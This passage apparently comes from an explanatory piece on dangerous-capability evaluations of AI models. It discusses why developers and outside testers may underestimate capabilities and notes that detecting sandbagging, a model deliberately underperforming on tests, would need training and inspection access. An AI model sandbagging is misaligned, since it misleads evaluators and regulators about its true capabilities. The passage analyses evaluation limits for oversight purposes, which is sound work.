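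Developers have reasons to want a low score, since a model below a threshold is exempt from expensive safeguards and, in some places, stricter regulation. They might stop looking for better prompts too early. Outside testers have less reason to do this, but they often have little time and can see only the model's answers. When the American and British safety institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they called their findings preliminary because of limits on time and resources. To check for sandbagging, outside testers would also need permission to train the model and examine its inner workings.
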